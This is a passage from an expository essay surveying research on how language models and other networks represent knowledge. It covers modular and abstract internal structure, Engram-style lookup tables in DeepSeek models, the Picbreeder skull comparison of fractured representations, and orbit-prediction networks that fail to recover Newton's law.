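In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) looked for the abstract format that Bernardi and colleagues had found in monkeys. In each trial, a language model saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answered "left" or "right". Correct answers earned an imaginary $5 or $25. As in the monkeys' task, all four correct answers sometimes switched without warning. A model that stored each word's answer separately would have to learn the new answers one by one, but a model that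 tracked which set of rules applied could switch all four after one mistake.

Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the trial right after its first mistake. In these sessions, models got that trial right about 80% of the time, and people more than 90%. But before further training, the open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, showed inference in only about 16% of sessions, much less often than people did.

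The researchers then applied Bernardi and colleagues' test to the open models' internal states. They trained a decoder to identify the context (the current set of rules) from some of the words and tested it on the others.

| What the decoder had to identify | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Context, ordinary test | 79% | 86% |
| Context, tested on words left out of training | 75% | 85% |
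| Which word the model saw, ordinary test | 99% | 99% |

The models always represented the words clearly, but in these sessions the context became easier to read in a way that carried over between words. The ordinary test improved too, so the models had more information about the context as well as a more abstract format for it.

Two interventions provide evidence on whether the format matters. Training the models on many sequences from similar tasks raised the share of sessions with inference to 76%, and the format became more abstract although that wasn't a training objective. Zeng and Wang then trained the format directly, without giving the models practice in predicting answers. They trained the internal states so that the difference between the two contexts pointed in the same direction whatever the other variables were, and the share of sessions with inference rose to 43%. In a comparison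 of layers, the same training improved accuracy by 21 percentage points in the higher layers, but by only 5 in the lower ones, which was not statistically significant.

This is close to the direct test that research on animals lacks. But the training used knowledge of each state's context, so it may also have given the models more information about the context.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

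Nobody has a complete list of the hidden causes behind real text, which makes it hard to check whether a model tracks them. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, addressed this by adding a known one. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its internal state in one of eight directions, chosen to be unrelated to one another. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer, with 110 million weights, on the text alone.

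A probe on the new transformer identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how each direction affected the writing. A transformer trained on text whose direction jumped at random among the eight reached 52% on the same documents, so most of this accuracy didn't depend on the ring.

The clearer result came when Jerpelea averaged the transformer's internal states for each of the eight directions and found that the averages formed a ring in the right order. Each switch was to a neighbouring direction, so the ring might have come from traces of the previous direction that remained just after a switch. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the text before each document's first switch. The ring was fainter but still accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange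 eight items on a ring, the true arrangement fit best. In two comparison networks, it ranked far from the top.

The transformer had therefore learned how the eight states were related, which a table of eight unrelated labels would not contain. But the experiment had only one planted variable, so it couldn't test whether a network keeps several variables separate, as the transformers studied by Shai and colleagues did with artificial data.

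### Modules that single units don't reveal

A whole calculation, like a feature, can be separate without having its own units. Saha and colleagues looked for separate calculations using double dissociation, a standard test in neurology. If damage to one brain area impairs speech but not vision, and damage to another impairs vision but not speech, the two abilities probably rely on separate mechanisms.

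They applied the test to recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, and compared two tasks that had nothing in common. They used two types of network, only one of which allowed units to have negative activity. They first tried to divide the units into two groups, one for each task. They then allowed the network's internal space to be rotated before the division, and finally any linear transformation within limits. A score of zero means that removing the parts didn't selectively impair the tasks.

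| Type of network | Dividing the units | After a rotation | After a linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative activity | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Negative activity allowed | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The second type of network seemed to have no modules until the researchers rotated its internal space. Similarly, units that encode u and v, the mixtures of a face's width and smile, don't show the two features separately until someone rotates them back to x and y. The difference between the two types of network also fits Whittington and colleagues' finding that units are more likely to specialise when their activity can't be negative.

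Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in language models. They looked for one part of the internal space that grouped sentences by grammatical structure and another that grouped them by meaning. When they simply sorted one model's units into two groups, the meaning group was still two thirds as good as the grammar group at finding sentences with matching grammar. After they applied a linear transformation, the meaning part was 6% as good. The separation was uneven, because the grammar part was still about a third as good as the meaning part at matching meanings.

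The evidence from the language models is weaker than that from the recurrent networks, because the researchers didn't remove the parts to see what the models could no longer do. The language models store information about grammar and meaning in largely separate directions, but they may not use the two independently.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Some evidence for lookup comes from the feed-forward layers, which make up a large share of a transformer and process each token separately. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that these layers work as key-value memories. Each unit has a key, which is a pattern it responds to, and a value, which it adds to the residual stream when the pattern appears. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites several later findings that support this view. Researchers have identified units linked to particular facts,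 traced the recall of facts to particular feed-forward layers, and changed single facts by editing those layers without retraining the model.

Unlike a lookup table, such a memory lets an input match many keys to different degrees, and the layer adds up all their values. The layer can therefore respond sensibly to a phrase that wasn't in the training data if the phrase partly matches some keys, much as a kernel method combines its stored examples. A key can itself respond to a feature, so finding a key-value memory doesn't rule out features.

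### Does the Othello network understand the board?

The same ambiguity appears in a debate about Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves. Yet probes could read the contents of each square from its internal state, and changing its representation of a square changed the moves it predicted. Many researchers took this as evidence that it had learned a world model and not merely memorised moves.

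Others studied how the network works out what is on each square and described its method as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each cover a few squares. In Othello, a player who places a disc captures any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between that disc and another of the player's own. People learn this rule once and apply it anywhere on the board. A bag of heuristics could have one rule for a capture along the top row and another for the same capture one row down, and learning the first wouldn't help with the second.

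Such a collection would still be tiny compared with a table of whole boards. There are 960 lines that a move could capture, counting every starting square, direction and length. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^64 boards, about 3 × 10^30. A network with 960 rules has decomposed the board into squares and lines, and uses lookup only for the pieces. So both descriptions of Othello-GPT can be right. The network holds information about the board in a form it uses, and it may obtain it without the single general rule a person would write down.

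### A language model with a lookup table built in

In January 2026 Cheng and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, introduced Engram, a memory that adds real lookup tables to a language model. At each token, Engram uses a fixed formula to turn the last two or three tokens into row numbers, then adds the contents of those rows to the residual stream. Different phrases can share a row by accident, so Engram uses several formulas and combines the results. A gate reduces the influence of the retrieved information if it doesn't fit the model's current internal state.

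The tables cover only short phrases because there are too many longer ones. A later version of Engram has a vocabulary of 99,092 tokens, which can form about 10^15 three-token phrases, so even phrases this short have to share rows in the tables.

To see whether lookup helps, Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In one model, the researchers replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts with Engram tables.

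| Test | Experts only | Experts and tables |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The tables improved reasoning the most, although one might expect them to help mainly with facts. Cheng and colleagues explain this with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". An ordinary model needs about six layers to get from "Wales", a country, to a particular person. A table can supply the person almost immediately, which leaves more layers for other work. In support of this, the fifth layer of the model with tables most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without them.

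In smaller models, performance was best when phrase lookup tables held 20% to 25% of the weights that are idle for any given token. Larger shares made performance worse, because the tables can't do the computation of the experts they replace.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the tables in a trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. The model always had its tables during training, so the drop may exaggerate how much it depended on them.

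### Lookup in a current model

DeepSeek has since built Engram into a model for general use. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion weights in lookup tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network, so the tables hold about a quarter of the total. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the tables to zero, and the model's accuracy on questions about obscure subjects fell from 52% to 16%. Its answers were still well formed, but more of them had the facts wrong.

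They also stored the tables less precisely to save memory. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the full model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, while the compressed version answered Ellen Gilchrist. Compression lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by only 1.5 on the most popular.

We would expect this from the counting arguments about lookup tables. The author of a little-known novel doesn't follow from anything else about the novel, so no set of features can replace the stored fact. Adding two numbers is different, because the answers follow a rule.

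Even these tables depend on the rest of the network to determine when a stored entry is relevant. A phrase has the same row wherever it occurs, but the gate adjusts that row's influence to the context. For the phrase "a good", Chen and colleagues measured a gate strength more than 50 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason".

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from another Chinese developer, has tables similar to DeepSeek's, and *NGM* (2026) lists several other language models and methods with lookup memories. The success of these tables shows that a capable model can perform better by doing some of its work by lookup. But engineers chose to add them, so their success doesn't prove that ordinary transformers contain anything similar.

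### Do these findings apply to the newest models?

The evidence for lookup comes from a current model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the evidence for decomposition comes mostly from older or smaller ones. According to DeepSeek, its model matches leading closed models on standard tests of agents, though not on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, the language models that Saha and colleagues tested had at most 1.5 billion weights, and Jerpelea's had 110 million. Zeng and Wang included closed models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced, but could test only these models' behaviour, not their internal states.

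Two trends suggest that decomposition doesn't disappear as models grow. In Zeng and Wang's experiment, the share of sessions in which open models showed inference increased with the logarithm of model size, with a correlation of 0.83. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. Neither comparison included models close in size to today's largest.

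The particular mechanisms are less likely to carry over to newer models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B both split addition into smaller problems, but the researchers described the pieces as estimates and last digits in Haiku and as a set of remainders in Llama. A newer model might use either method or something else. Current models also often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, whereas these experiments examined how a model produces a single token. When a model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back later, part of the decomposition is in the text, where researchers can read it without a probe.

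## Can a system be capable without well-separated parts?

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B both split problems into parts, but that doesn't show they had to. A system that performed as well without separate parts would refute the claim that capability requires them. The two main candidates are robots with no central model of the world and networks that produce the right outputs from poorly separated internal features.

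### Robots without a central model

Many mobile robots of the 1980s worked in stages. One program built a model of the room from the robot's sensors, another planned a route through the model, and a third drove the wheels. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) proposed leaving out the model. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look at the furniture whenever it needs to, while a stored map may be out of date. A companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason*, adds that the design of computers shaped researchers' ideas about thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different.

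Allen, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and three layers of behaviour. The lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. All three ran at once, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Another robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. The part that found a can stopped the robot in front of it, and the arm began to reach whenever the wheels had stopped turning, so the first part did not need to send the arm a message.

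Brooks still decomposes his robots, but he divides them by activity instead of by stages such as perceiving and planning. He describes them as "decomposed into independent and parallel activity producers". He also thought that nobody yet understood human-level intelligence well enough to divide it into the right pieces. Anna Jordanous quotes that passage in her 2020 retrospective on the paper.

The robots used features too. Allen's lowest layer treated each sonar reading as a push away from whatever the sensor had detected, and added up the pushes. This is an adding rule like the booking program's. If each of the twelve sensors could report ten distances, a lookup table for the same behaviour would need 10^12 entries.

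The usual objection is that a robot can't look at things that are absent or haven't happened yet. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called problems of this kind "representation-hungry". For example, when the delivery robot passed a lit window and then reached a closed door, nothing at the door showed whether the window was lit, so the robot had to remember it or drive back. Toto, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, could return to places out of sight only because its designer, Maja Matarić, had it store each landmark in its own small behaviour. Richens and colleagues' theorem also counts against Brooks for agents that must achieve many long-term goals, though it doesn't establish what form their knowledge must take.

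Brooks's robots show that an agent can do useful work without a central model, but because they had many separate parts, they aren't evidence that an agent can do without such parts.

### Breeding a picture of a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) poses a more direct challenge by comparing two networks that draw the same picture but differ greatly internally.

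One of them came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning its colour. Users looked at 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked. The site then made random changes to the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding units or connections, and showed the results as the next 15. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding, and they often had no target in mind. One lineage became symmetrical early on, later resembled a face, and eventually produced a skull.

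Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network as an ordinary layered network that did exactly the same calculation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect. Each has only 65,536 possible inputs, one for each pixel, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Plotting a unit's activity at every pixel gives another picture, which shows what that unit contributes.

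In the evolved network, most of these pictures were symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and some units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. The whole network had only 24 different patterns. The trained copy had many more, most of them irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull didn't match until the final layer.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. Changing weights in the copy distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. In a similar comparison using an apple, one weight in the evolved network swung the stem from side to side.

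### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal state a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if it stores one idea several times in unconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another.

Suppose a network has to draw a skull with two eyes, each 0.2 wide, centred at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. It could use one rule for both eyes, darkening every pixel whose horizontal distance from the middle is within 0.1 of 0.5, or it could use a separate rule for each eye. The pictures would be identical, but changing 0.1 to 0.2 in the single rule widens both eyes, while the same change to one of the separate rules widens only one. The network with two rules is fractured. A network that stored the sum and difference of the eye width and the mouth width would be entangled, like the booking program that did this for breakfast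 and pool.

A fractured representation therefore fails to store information compactly, and an entangled one fails to store it in separate parts. The copy still had all the information it needed to draw the skull. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still give different results when somebody intervenes.

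Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large language models. They think this could limit how well models generalise, create and keep learning.

### Could the copy's features just be rotated?

A rotation can hide separate features without changing any output, so the copy might have had orderly features along directions that didn't match its units. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer's features using principal component analysis, which made the pictures only slightly more orderly. They also changed whole columns of weights in random directions, which is like changing a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the copy's skull still lost its shape.

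These tests are good evidence that the copy lacked internal symmetry. If nearly all of a network's features are symmetrical, any mixture of them is too, so the evolved network passes no matter which directions the researchers pick. They are weaker evidence about whether the copy had separate features for the eyes and mouth. In a space of 100 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any particular one by only about 0.1, so random changes would almost always miss such features. Saha and colleagues found hidden modules in their recurrent networks by searching for the transformation that best revealed them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one of many possible transformations.

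### What a single picture can show

The paper examines in depth only three of the thousands of pictures that Picbreeder users discovered. The comparison is also biased towards the evolved networks. Users chose from random variations, so they would have found little to pick in a lineage whose variations were mostly ruined skulls. Their choices therefore selected for networks in which small changes look meaningful. The weight tests measure this same property, which the copy's training did not reward.

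The choice between evolution and gradient descent doesn't fully explain the contrast. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study that gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm finished pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the original networks. Simulated evolution towards a fixed goal also tends to produce tangled wiring unless connections are penalized.

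Another limit is that the copy trained on every pixel it would ever have to draw, so it gained nothing from treating the two halves alike. A network that had to draw skulls it hadn't seen would benefit from learning that they are symmetrical, and Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls as a future experiment. Shai and colleagues' transformers, which were continually given new sequences, did learn separate factors by gradient descent.

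### Follow-up experiments

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) turned the weight test into a score in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score was the share of weights for which the model answered yes. Networks cut down by three standard methods scored zero. Removing units that behaved almost like others in the same layer and then retraining worked better. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining features were more symmetrical. The score also depended on the number of layers, peaking at a different depth for each picture.

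The score is imperfect because a weight that hardly affects the picture counts as a success. But the results suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions if the network has suitable wiring.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the wiring the same and changed the training. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the original paper. They first confirmed that a network trained by ordinary gradient descent to copy a Picbreeder butterfly develops irregular features. They then added a second network to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, and penalised the main network for whatever the second couldn't reconstruct. Some runs failed. In the successful ones, the butterfly network's features were more symmetrical, but it drew the body slightly less accurately.

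The same penalty helped small transformers learn division modulo 97. The transformers trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems, and the researchers recorded how long they took to solve at least 99% of the other half. The table compares ordinary training with the version of the penalty that led to the fastest learning, which acted on the attention weights.

| Training | Weight decay | Median steps | Runs that succeeded |
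|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| With penalty | No | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| With penalty | Yes | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

This is the best evidence so far that more regular representations help a network generalise. It doesn't show that the regularity has to involve separate parts. In some versions, a second network with fixed random weights also shortened training, in one case from 98,000 steps to 33,000. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from limiting how much the activity can vary.

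Nobody seems to have repeated the evolved half of the comparison with new pictures. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models instead of human breeders, but it aimed to recreate the conditions of the original Picbreeder, not the quality of its representations.

### Pencils and chickens

Kumar and colleagues' first example from language models is GPT-3, released in 2020. When they told it there were 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked how many things there were, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked the same question about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 in all three. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures to add different kinds of object.

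A model with a single adding procedure could also make this mistake if it sometimes fed that procedure the wrong numbers or misreported the result, as Llama-3.1-8B did with months. Six trials can't distinguish these explanations without evidence from inside the model.

GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have learned either one general procedure or enough separate ones to cover the common cases.

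They also cite a Claude model's method for adding 36 and 59 as an example of piecemeal rules. The method may look inelegant, but the model used the same table of last digits in several unrelated tasks, and a fractured representation lacks that kind of reuse.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

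Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues gave the network some correct forces, trained it further to predict the rest, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

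They found something similar with the board game Othello. When they trained networks to report the whole board, the reported boards often had some squares wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves. To predict the next move, the networks had only needed to distinguish boards with different legal moves.

Three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on a small version of the orbit test. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the rest. The instructions didn't identify the values as forces, so the test measured whether the models would identify the law from the data, not whether they could state it.

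In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens didn't show which intervals were close together, and the network had only partly learned this. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise during training to make the predictions more stable.

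What the networks learned then depended on how much of the orbit they could see. With 100 past positions, the lengths of the ellipse's axes were almost perfectly readable from the network's internal state, while the force was less so. With only two positions, it was the other way round. Two positions are enough if the time step t is short, because

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × t²

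Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, where the acceleration towards the star is 1, and the time t between positions is 0.2. The planet was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). Without any force, it would continue to (1.02, 0.20). The star pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to its correct next position of (0.98, 0.20). A network that sees only the first two positions has to compute this pull, whereas one that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue the ellipse.

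The networks with long histories predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy didn't favor Newton's description. Their ellipses were also a decomposition, since the length of an axis is a feature of an orbit. So failing to find Newton's law in a network doesn't show that the network has no separate parts. It may have divided the world in a way that suits its training task but is of little use for another. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, though, which show that information is present but not that the network could apply it to a new task.

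### What new mathematical proofs show

By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Kumar and colleagues had hypothesized that fractured representations would do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data to learn from. If these systems have fractured representations, that didn't prevent them from finding important new results.

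But the proofs don't show that the systems' internal parts are cleanly divided, just as a perfect picture didn't show this for the copied skull. An unreliable system can also succeed if its problem divides into well-separated steps, whether or not the network itself has well-separated parts. Suppose a system gets each step of a proof right 90% of the time, and the proof has 100 steps. It will complete the proof without a mistake only about once in 38,000 attempts. If a proof checker catches each mistake as it happens, the system can redo just that step, and it will need about 111 step attempts in total. Simon's watchmaker Hora benefited in the same way, because he lost only the unit he was working on.

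Direct evidence about how language models work internally is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues point to orderly internal patterns for days of the week and colours, but they also cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics neatly and thinly covered ones badly.

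### Where the two views differ

Kumar and colleagues call people who expect good representations to develop as models grow "representational optimists". Some optimists also doubt that disorganized representations inside a model matter. The two sides make different predictions about what will be difficult for models.

Kumar and colleagues predict that, when faced with novel combinations, a model will apply an idea in one setting and fail to apply it in another. In 2025 the image generator in GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's. Optimists expect such failures to disappear with more data and larger models, as GPT-3's trouble with poultry did. But a model could also stop making these mistakes by memorising more cases, so the useful tests are on combinations that its training data couldn't have included. By that standard, new proofs support the optimists, at least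 in mathematics.

The views also differ on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning skills after its original training. A model that learns a better arithmetic method in calculus should also improve at physics if both use one shared procedure, but it won't if each has its own. Llama-3.1-8B uses a shared procedure to add numbers and months, so the optimists' prediction looks more likely in that case. But Clune and colleagues' evolved networks adapted to a new goal much faster when a penalty on connections had made them more modular, which suggests that separation can matter a great deal even between networks with perfect scores. In Brooks's robots, a designer can add a layer without rebuilding the ones below, as long as the new behaviour only has to override the old ones.

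Editing a model should show the difference most clearly. Suppose the rules of Othello changed so that players could no longer capture along diagonals. A network with one general capture rule might need a single adjustment. A network with a separate rule for each line would have to unlearn 328 of its 960 rules, and if these were entangled with the others, some of its horizontal and vertical captures would go wrong too. Someone who thinks messy internals are harmless would expect a little retraining to fix this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could change the language of an answer without changing its meaning, so at least some edits to large models change only what was intended.
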